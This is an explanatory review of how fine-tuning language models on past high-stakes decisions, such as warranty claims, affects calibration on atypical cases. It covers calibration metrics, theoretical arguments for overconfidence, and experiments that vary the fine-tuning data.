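# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Typical Cases and Calibration on Atypical Cases in High-Stakes Decisions

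## Fine-tuning, confidence and unusual cases

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on examples from one task or field. Insurers, lenders, hospitals and courts have many such examples in their past decisions, and a model trained on these records can propose decisions on new cases. Most new cases resemble many old ones, but some do not. Suppose a car owner makes a warranty claim for a dead engine control unit, and the mechanic finds that rainwater reached the unit along the cable of a reversing camera that the dealer fitted before the sale. The warranty covers the control unit, excludes water damage and has no clause on accessories from the dealer. A model fine-tuned on the insurer's past claims will still return a decision, such as "reject", with a probability that the decision is right, and if that probability is high enough, no adjuster looks at the claim.

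The hypothesis is that fine-tuning on mostly ordinary decisions can raise a model's average accuracy while making the model more confident, but no more accurate, on cases like the rainwater one. This requires separate evidence that the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger on unusual cases than on usual ones, and that fine-tuning increases this difference. Researchers have documented the first claim far more directly than the second, and some have found that fine-tuning brings confidence closer to accuracy.

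### Training on past decisions

Warranty claims are also where Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, tried the method at scale. They took about 2.0 million vehicle claims from PCMI Corporation, which supplies software to insurers and car makers. In each claim a technician had written three short texts: the customer's complaint, its cause, and the correction, meaning the repair performed. The researchers gave a language model of eight billion parameters the complaint and the cause, and trained it to produce the correction. This is supervised fine-tuning. Every training example pairs an input with an answer that somebody recorded, and training makes the recorded answer more probable by minimising

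$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},\,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the text of claim $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the recorded correction, $T_i$ is the length of that correction and $N$ is the number of claims. A recorded token adds about 0.01 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.99, and about 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.10. Mo and colleagues froze the model's original weights and trained small added matrices, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) that takes relatively little compute.

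The sum runs over recorded claims, so a repair with ten thousand records contributes ten thousand times as often as a repair with one. Warranty data are unbalanced in this way. Mo and colleagues describe the repair frequencies in their records as heavy-tailed, and the vocabulary as having a long tail of rare words. The target is whatever the technician wrote down, even if it was wrong.

About 80% of the fine-tuned model's evaluated outputs were nearly identical to the recorded correction, a much higher share than general-purpose commercial models achieved. This large practical gain explains the method's appeal. But the nine automatic measures and the human scoring that Mo and colleagues used all compare the model's text with the recorded text. None of them measures the model's confidence, and the 80% average doesn't show how well the model handles rare repairs.

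### Where the confidence figure comes from

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives formulas for the three main ways researchers measure it. The first uses the output probabilities. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$, researchers usually take the geometric mean, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln \ell_i\right)$, so that long answers don't score low just because of their length. The second is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The third is to ask the same question $n$ times and take the share of replies that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, compares 27 variants of these methods, of which ten use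 token probabilities, thirteen use agreement between replies and four use stated confidence.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore need to measure confidence the same way both times, because the effect of a different prompt could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

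### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the standard illustration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, and 80 of them should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

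$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one on the same pictures. The modern network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

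The definition concerns a whole population of answers, so nobody can check it on a single case. The most common summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, often one of ten bins of equal width. If a bin holds a fifth of all answers, with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, it adds 0.02 to the sum. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out two weaknesses. The value depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, and it falls towards zero if a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

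The Brier score closes that second loophole. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a wrong answer at confidence 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81, and the same wrong answer at 0.6 receives 0.36. The score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Because it depends on both calibration and accuracy, a model can improve its score by getting more answers right while its calibration gets worse.

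A claims office that only wants to know which answers to check first needs confidences in the right order, whatever their values. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 30% of questions and gives 30% confidence to every one of them, which has near-zero ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. A model could also inflate all its confidences and keep a perfect ranking, because AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. Good ranking alone will not make a rule such as "pay without review at 0.9 or above" safe, because the rule depends on the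 confidence values.

### What counts as an atypical case

An atypical case is one with few or no similar examples in the training data. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term from psychology in *Beyond Confidence*. A sparrow, for example, is a typical bird and a penguin is an atypical one. They measure atypicality by how improbable the input is under the training distribution. An atypical case may still belong to the population the model was built for. The rainwater claim, for instance, is still a warranty claim, and the organisation owes the customer an answer.

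Ambiguity is a different problem from atypicality, because even a familiar claim can divide experienced adjusters. For instance, a worn clutch could reflect either a defect or hard driving, and the insurer may have a thousand such claims on file, half paid and half refused. Low confidence is then the correct output, and more records of the same kind will not raise it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data. In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a drawing that could equally be labelled "hog" or "comic book" is typical but ambiguous, while a toy hog unlike anything in the training pictures is atypical, and a classifier may still label it with high confidence. Among predictions made with similar confidence, their models were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical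 inputs than on typical ones.

Some cases should never have reached the model, such as a claim for a lost suitcase sent to a system for car repairs, because none of the answers it can choose from is right. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) classes inputs as anomalies if they come from an unrelated dataset with different possible answers, and as distribution shift if the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same. More generally, distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It describes a whole stream of cases, whereas atypicality describes one case. Both terms apply when an insurer starts selling cover for electric cars and claims that were once rare arrive every day.

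Atypical cases are often harder, so a study that finds more overconfidence on them may have found an effect of difficulty rather than atypicality. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* addresses a similar problem in comparing a model's answers in English and in African languages. It sorts the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English and compares how well confidence ranks the answers within each group. Few comparisons of typical and atypical cases can be taken at face value without a similar control for difficulty.

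### Four measurements

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. An insurer tests a model on 10,000 claims, 9,500 typical and 500 atypical, before and after fine-tuning. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model's confidence in each test is the same for every claim in a group, and confidence is divided into ten bins of equal width.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
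| Typical cases: accuracy, mean confidence | 90%, 89% | 96%, 96% |
| Atypical cases: accuracy, mean confidence | 65%, 70% | 60%, 93% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.75% | 94.2% |
| Gap weighted by group size | 1.2 points | 1.65 points |
| Largest gap in any confidence bin | 5 points | 1.65 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.054 |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Gap on atypical cases alone | 5 points | 33 points |

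Wrong answers fall from 1,125 to 580, and most managers would approve the new model on that figure. The gap weighted by group size barely changes, at $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 33 = 1.65$ points, because atypical claims make up only a twentieth of the total. ECE has the same values here. The Brier score and the AUROC both improve. Even the largest gap in any bin, a measure meant to catch the worst case, shrinks from 5 points to 1.65, because the atypical claims have moved up into the same bin as the typical ones. But the model now gets 200 atypical claims wrong, up from 175, and gives them a confidence of 93%. These are confident errors, wrong answers with confidence high enough for the case to skip human review.

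The model's overconfidence would grow if atypical claims became more common. If they rose from 5% to 20% of the total, the fine-tuned model would be right 88.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 95.4%. This overall gap of 6.6 points would be four times what the insurer measured before deploying the model. The fine-tuned model would still be more accurate than the original, which would be right 85% of the time.

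So the claim needs four measurements of accuracy and confidence: on typical cases before fine-tuning, on atypical cases before, on typical cases after, and on atypical cases after. Writing $G$ for mean confidence minus accuracy, the quantity of interest is

$$\bigl(G_{\text{atypical}}^{\text{after}}-G_{\text{atypical}}^{\text{before}}\bigr)-\bigl(G_{\text{typical}}^{\text{after}}-G_{\text{typical}}^{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

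In the example this is $(33-5)-(0-(-1))=27$ points. A researcher who tests only the fine-tuned model can show that it is overconfident on unusual cases, but the original model may have been just as overconfident. A researcher who tests both models, but only on atypical cases, cannot tell a weakness specific to those cases from a general rise in confidence. Comparing both models on a pooled test set is probably easiest, but it could produce reassuring results like those in the middle rows of the table.

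Readers can therefore start to judge what a study can establish by checking which of the four measurements it reports. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for instance, compare typical with atypical cases in trained models, which provides evidence on the first claim but does not settle the second. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures.

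### Typed decision models

Several recent experiments on calibration use typed decision models, a new kind of model built for yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions. A typed decision model takes a description of a case, a question and a list of options that the caller writes, and returns a probability for each option but no text. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and open models with a similar interface followed within days. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes training aimed at calibrated decisions and promises that "higher confidence means higher accuracy". According to TypeSafe's *Introduction* to the product, Jev can pick from a list, score a case on a rubric or give the probability that a statement is true.

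Typed-decision models are useful for research on confidence because they return probabilities with their answers, so nobody has to reconstruct them from the tokens of a generated sentence. Whether those probabilities are reliable has to be tested. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of a model that sorts customer messages and returns "billing, 0.97", a figure that software can act on immediately whether or not it is reliable. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports tests of an open model named Laya, in which answers to one group of questions had a mean confidence of 0.95 but were right only 72.2% of the time. An office that accepted answers at 0.9 or above and passed the rest to a person would have accepted those errors.

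Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers on such models from the days after Jev's release and concluded that users must check calibration separately for each model and each workload. One of the reviewed studies shows the same pattern in real data as the example of the invented insurer. On the task of detecting alignment failures, Jev's ECE was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median ECE on individual benchmarks was 0.168. Jev's mean probability differed from the base rate on each benchmark, and these differences largely cancelled out when the benchmarks were pooled.

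TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, as Tang and Zheng note, so outsiders cannot tell directly which cases are rare in that data. They can group cases by how unusual they are in the world, or in an organisation's own files, and hope that this roughly matches how rare they are in the training data. Researchers who fine-tune an open model themselves can at least count the similar examples in the data they added.

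## Mathematical reasons for overconfidence on unusual inputs

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on recorded decisions, and the loss can keep falling long after the model gets all of them right, because the model can still become more confident in those answers. This is the simplest mathematical reason to expect overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why unusual cases in particular would be affected. Other arguments may explain that, but each relies on assumptions that real fine-tuning only partly meets.

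### Training after the answers are right

Take a model that chooses between two decisions, "pay" and "reject". For each claim it computes a score $s$ for the recorded decision, which is positive when the model favours that decision. It turns the score into a probability $p$, and training minimises the loss $\ell$:

$$p=\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \ell=-\log p,\qquad \frac{d\ell}{ds}=-(1-p)$$

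This is the cross-entropy loss, which fine-tuning sums over the tokens of a recorded answer. The derivative is negative at every finite score, so a training step on this claim always raises its score, though more weakly as $p$ nears 1. At a score of 2, the model is already right, with confidence 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Raising the score to 4 increases the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018 without changing the decision.

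In the simplest models, the score is a weighted sum of the input's features, so doubling every weight doubles every score, including those of claims outside the training data. If an unusual claim's score rises from 1 to 2, the model's confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Accuracy doesn't improve, because the decision depends on the sign of the score, which stays the same.

Suppose the model was right on 98% of familiar claims with a score of 2 and 73% of unusual claims with a score of 1, both before and after the doubling. Before the doubling, it was underconfident by 10 points on the familiar claims and well calibrated on the unusual ones. Afterwards, it is well calibrated on the familiar claims and overconfident by 15 points on the unusual ones. If familiar claims are the great majority, overall calibration has improved.

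The example assumes that accuracy on the unusual claims was only 73%, which does not follow from the loss. Doubling the scores would have the same effect on a familiar but ambiguous claim with a score of 1, and would leave a claim with a score of 0 at a probability of 0.5.

With more than two options, each option $i$ has a score $f_i$ and the probability $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proved that multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 never changes which option scores highest and never lowers that option's probability. They also trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object. The size of its scores grew throughout training, both for pictures of those objects and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

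Wei and colleagues then changed the loss so that the size of the scores no longer affected it. At a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures, the share of house numbers that passed fell from 50.33% to 8.03%. This is good evidence that growing scores cause some of the overconfidence. But the result may not carry over to atypical cases, because a house number, unlike the rainwater claim, has no right answer among the options.

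### What stops the growth

Scores grow without limit only if some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) covers this case, in which no finite weights minimize the logistic loss and the weights grow towards infinity.

Conflicting records stop training from pushing a model's confidence towards 1. If an insurer has 1,000 nearly identical claims and paid 880 of them, the loss on the group is lowest at a score of about 2 for "pay", which gives a confidence of 0.88. Any higher score adds more loss on the 120 refusals than it removes on the payments. A rare claim may have only one record, with nothing to conflict with it. If that record is a rejection, training will keep pushing the probability of "reject" towards 1, even though experienced adjusters might split 60 to 40 on the claim. This is a reason for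 overconfidence that is specific to rare cases, at least those in the training data and others close to them. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) contains a related argument, that fitting atypical training examples with ambiguous content or labels can cause overconfidence.

Real fine-tuning stops after a finite number of steps, so the infinite limit only indicates a direction. According to *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), penalizing large scores gives the loss a finite minimum, and the scores cluster around a target value. Rising confidence still seems to be common in practice. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not their quality improved.

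### A formal definition of atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a_X(x)=-\max_y \log \Pr(X=x\mid Y=y)$$

An insurer would apply this to the rainwater claim by estimating how probable such a claim is among those it paid and among those it refused, then taking the negative logarithm of the larger probability. A claim is therefore atypical only if it is unusual among both paid and refused claims. Nobody knows these probabilities for real data, so for image classifiers and small text classifiers the researchers fitted Gaussian distributions to the features in the network's last hidden layer.

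For large language models, the measure of atypicality was the negative log-probability that the model gives to the prompt. This is easy to compute, but it measures how improbable the wording is, so a claim that raises a strange question in ordinary words could count as typical. Log-probabilities also add up over tokens, so long prompts tend to count as more atypical than short ones.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also define the atypicality of an answer, $-\log\Pr(Y=y)$, which is high for a rare one such as an unusual repair.

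### A theorem for logistic regression

Theorem 3.1 in the same paper connects atypicality with overconfidence in a model simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and its atypicality is $\|x\|^2/2$, so inputs far from the centre are atypical. The true probability of a positive answer is $\sigma(\langle\beta^*,x\rangle)$ for a fixed vector $\beta^*$. Logistic regression computes an estimate $\hat\beta$ from $n$ examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the inputs are sorted into equal-sized groups by distance from the centre, the average of confidence minus accuracy is never negative, and it rises with each group farther from the centre.

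The proof starts from the errors in $\hat\beta$. With finite data the estimate is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction, at an angle $\hat\theta$ to $\beta^*$. For inputs with a fitted score $s$, the true score is on average only

$$\frac{\|\beta^*\|}{\|\hat\beta\|}\cos\hat\theta\; s$$

which is closer to zero than $s$. The fitted probabilities are therefore too extreme. When $d/n$ is small, the gap at confidence $u=\sigma(s)$ is approximately

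$$u-\Pr(Y=1\mid\hat P=u)\approx\frac{d}{n}\bigl[c_1\,s\,\sigma'(s)-c_2\,\sigma''(s)\bigr]$$

with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The bracket is positive for every positive score, which gives overconfidence. Doubling the number of examples halves the gap, so smaller samples give larger gaps. The last step brings in distance. An input's score is its distance from the centre, times the length of $\hat\beta$, times a factor for direction, so distant inputs tend to have larger scores. The bracket grows with the score for scores between 0 and 1, and the distant groups therefore have larger gaps.

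That range is narrow. A score of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73, and the theorem assumes a short $\beta^*$, so most cases are hard to decide. Above a score of about 1.5, or a confidence of 0.82, both terms in the bracket shrink again. The formula therefore does not imply that the gap grows at confidences of 0.9 or 0.95, where an office might let a case skip review.

The accuracy in the formula also depends only on confidence. In the theorem, the model is more overconfident on distant inputs because its confidence is higher there. The theorem therefore doesn't show that, of two answers given with the same confidence, the one on the more atypical input is less likely to be right. The atypical inputs aren't very distant either. With 1,000 dimensions, about two thirds of all inputs are within roughly 2% of the same distance from the centre.

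The theorem's most important limitation here is that it leaves out pretraining and fine-tuning. It concerns one layer trained from scratch, on data that follow exactly the kind of rule the layer can represent, with test cases from the same distribution. For a fine-tuned language model, it isn't clear what should count toward $n$, because the pretraining data may include thousands of documents about rainwater damage while the insurer's files include none. The theorem supports a link between scarce data and overconfidence in one simple setting, but it doesn't compare calibration before and after fine-tuning.

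### The tests of 2023

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested trained models, including an image classifier (ResNet50), a text classifier (RoBERTa) and an early language model tuned to follow instructions (Alpaca-7B). They divided the test inputs into equal-sized groups by atypicality and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for each group.

| Model and task | ECE, from the most typical group to the most atypical |
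|---|---|
| ResNet50, objects in photographs | 0.021, 0.029, 0.041, 0.042, 0.078 |
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.005, 0.016, 0.034, 0.061, 0.065 |
| Alpaca-7B, film reviews | 0.023, 0.024, 0.051, 0.063 |
| Alpaca-7B, news topics | 0.180, 0.165, 0.169, 0.202 |
| Alpaca-7B, types of question | 0.139, 0.217, 0.238, 0.207 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) clearly rises with atypicality for the two classifiers and for film reviews. On news topics, however, the middle groups have the lowest ECE, and on question types the third group has the highest. Alpaca-7B's accuracy fell with atypicality on all three tasks, from 88.7% to 75.6% on film reviews, so the difficulty of atypical inputs could explain part of the rise in ECE.

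The researchers found much larger differences when they grouped images by how rare the correct answer was in the training data. For one classifier, ECE rose from 0.019 for the most common classes to 0.324 for the rarest. However, grouping cases by the correct answer can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on rare cases. Suppose that 90% of a set of identical-looking claims need a common repair and 10% need a rare one. A model that predicts the common repair every time with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is always wrong on the claims that need the rare repair. An office can't group new claims this way because it doesn't yet know the correct answers.

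All these tests measured models only after training, and those models are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models remain worse calibrated than their base models. That comparison covers models before and after tuning, but only for general instruction tuning, and it does not separate typical from atypical questions.

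### Why an average guarantee does not cover a rare group

Some statistical methods guarantee an error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the data. The best known, conformal prediction, uses held-out cases to set the width of an interval, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10–15 mmHg", so that at least 95% of the intervals contain the true value. The 95% is an average over all patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that the intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for everyone else. If 5% of patients are under 25, the intervals would have to be right for all the others. Good overall calibration can hide poor calibration on a rare group in the same way, as in the example of the invented insurer.

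A stronger guarantee would be 95% coverage for each patient given that patient's characteristics. Barber and colleagues restate a proof by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that no useful method can provide this for every possible distribution. Where exact combinations of characteristics never repeat, the intervals would need infinite average length. This is because a finite sample almost never contains another patient with exactly the same characteristics, so the data cannot rule out that outcomes are different for that combination.

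A compromise would be to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to do this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Then at most 0.5% of all intervals miss, and even if all the misses fall in one group of that size, only 5% of its intervals are wrong. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better. For groups that make up one in a hundred patients, the overall requirement rises to 99.95%, and the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

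Guarantees are possible for groups named in advance, such as men under 25, if each group has enough held-out cases. An insurer could therefore get a guarantee for claims that involve dealer-fitted accessories once it has thought of that category and collected enough examples, but it cannot get one for every small group it hasn't thought of. More recent work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), studies guarantees between those that hold on average over all cases and those that hold for each individual case.

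These results concern what a method can guarantee. A model may still be well calibrated on rare cases, and we can learn something about those cases from the data if we assume, for example, that similar patients have similar outcomes. In practice, however, coverage can fall short. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set two conformal methods to 95% coverage on photographs, and both fell below that level on the atypical images.

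### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning itself can make a model perform worse on unusual inputs. They divide a network into a feature extractor, shaped by pretraining, and a head, the last layer, which turns features into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes both, while linear probing freezes the feature extractor and trains only the head.

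Their theory uses a two-layer linear model, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, with features $Bx$, head $v$ and squared loss. For training inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $Xu=0$ and training does not change the features $Bu$. The features of familiar inputs change, and the head adapts to them. The model then applies the same head to the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs.

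A small invented example shows the effect. The correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$. The pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. In all the training inputs, $x_2=0$. Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 and is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning from a head of 0, in very small steps, ends with a head of 1.25 and the feature $1.60x_1+x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly, since $1.25\times1.60=2$. But for an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the model returns 1.25 instead of the correct 2.

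If the head starts at 3 instead, the output on that input is 2.91. If these outputs were scores in a classifier, the first starting value would make the model underconfident on the unusual input, and the second would make it overconfident. Distortion therefore gives a reason for errors on unusual inputs, but it doesn't determine whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from the right one, the error outside the training directions stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. They then compared fine-tuning with training only the head, using real image classifiers and ten shifts, such as training on black bears and sloth bears and testing on brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%)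 but less accurate on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%), where it did better only on the two test sets that closely copied the training data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything gave the best averages, 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data.

The direct check of the mechanism is less convincing. In the linear theory, features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all, but on the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images nearly as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 on average, against 0.0188). Kumar and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with linear probing rather than with the model before any training on the task, and they measured accuracy rather than calibration. The theory fits a language model with a newly added classification layer better than one that writes its decision as text, because the latter keeps its pretrained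 output layer instead of starting from a random head.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the work to RoBERTa on text tasks. Training the head first again preserved the features and improved accuracy, but it did not help calibration. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a short passage, ECE was 21.7% with this method and 21.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number, reduced these to 5.5% and 5.1%. Tomihari and Sato attribute the problem to growth in the head's weights, but this cannot be the whole cause. In their own measurements, the calibration errors were almost equal even though the size of the head barely changed in ordinary fine-tuning, from 0.776 to 0.784, and reached 31 when the head was trained first. The size of the features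 also affects the scores and could explain why the errors were so similar.

A related idea is that fine-tuning makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining. *BaseCal* (2026) still lists this among the proposed causes of overconfidence, along with biased rewards and overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning data.

### Results that would count against the theory

Some evidence suggests that networks can become less confident on unusual inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. Under cross-entropy loss, that guess is the mix of answers in the training data. If a model were trained on the decisions of an insurer that pays half its claims, its confidence would drift towards 0.5 on very unusual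 claims, which is safe. If the insurer pays 95% of its claims, the model's confidence in "pay" would drift towards 0.95, so the same drift can also produce confident errors.

An experiment could change the proportion of each decision in the fine-tuning data to test whether overconfidence comes from outputs drifting to the average or from growing scores. If outputs drift to the average, confidence on the most unusual cases should follow those proportions. The growing-scores explanation gives no reason to expect this.

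Researchers can test the score argument by saving a model at several points after it has fitted its training data and giving each version the same atypical cases. If the argument is right, confidence should rise from version to version while the answers stay mostly the same. The argument fails for that model if confidence stays flat, or if confidence and accuracy rise together. If the extra training only multiplies all scores by the same factor, a single temperature should undo the growth for typical and atypical cases alike. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that more atypical groups needed higher temperatures, which counts against this simplest version of the argument.

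If distortion occurs, accuracy on atypical cases should fall below what a well-fitted head could achieve on the same pretrained features. A rise in confidence without that loss of accuracy would need another explanation.

The claim that scarcity contributes to overconfidence is the easiest to test. Researchers can add ten examples of one rare kind of case to the fine-tuning data, then a thousand, and keep everything else fixed. If the claim is right, the gap between confidence and accuracy on new cases of that kind should shrink. If it doesn't, the model was probably overconfident because the cases were hard, not because they were rare.

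## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

Testing whether the training data cause overconfidence requires training the same model on different datasets and giving every version the same test. The closest experiments vary how much of the information in the data the model had already learned, how many kinds of task the data cover, or which languages the data leave out. None adds examples of one rare kind of case while keeping everything else fixed.

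### Questions the model could already answer

The most controlled experiment is by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They used Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each training question repeatedly, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They called a question "known" if the model's top answer was right every time and "unknown" if the model never got it right. They set aside the rest.

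They then built six training sets of equal size from known and unknown questions, raising the share of known questions from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. After fine-tuning the model on each set, they tested it on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other datasets, ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) and MathQA (mathematics problems).

Calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and the other two collections. Replacing only a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it somewhat worse. Accuracy followed no regular pattern across the six sets, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the trend.

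During training on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, as the cross-entropy argument predicts for answers that are already right. During training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on known questions averaged above 85% confidence on both its wrong and right answers. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

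Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on questions from MathQA and medical exams, when they used three other models of up to 13 billion parameters, and when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one dataset. Bad labels are harder to rule out, because the questions that a model never gets right probably include some whose recorded answer is debatable or wrong. Training on those questions could keep the model's confidence low without teaching it anything.

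The experiment shows that the choice of training data can cause overconfidence. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to unusual cases, because calibration also got worse on new questions from the same collection.

### Constant confidence as accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA without sorting the questions, and tested it on six other datasets. Four of these were subjects from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE to give the highest value that mean confidence could have, since ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The sum equals mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin.

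| Test set | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (same source as the training data) | 84.8% | 11.2 | 96.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 13.5 | 97.6% |
| Culture | 79.5% | 17.6 | 97.1% |
| Business | 79.2% | 18.4 | 97.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 18.0 | 97.1% |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2 | 96.9% |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4 | 96.9% |

Accuracy falls by 11 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but the sum barely changes. Most likely, the model was about 97% confident on every subject, so each point of lost accuracy added a point of overconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, shows the same pattern, with sums between 98.1% and 99.4%.

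Both models were about as accurate on ARC-Easy as on OpenBookQA, so comparing their calibration on the two datasets helps separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. On ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B's ECE was 2.3 points higher, and Qwen2.5-7B's was almost the same (8.6 against 8.5). Most of the extra overconfidence outside the training domain therefore seems to arise because the questions are harder but the model's confidence doesn't fall. This is still a problem for an office that uses confidence to identify its hard cases.

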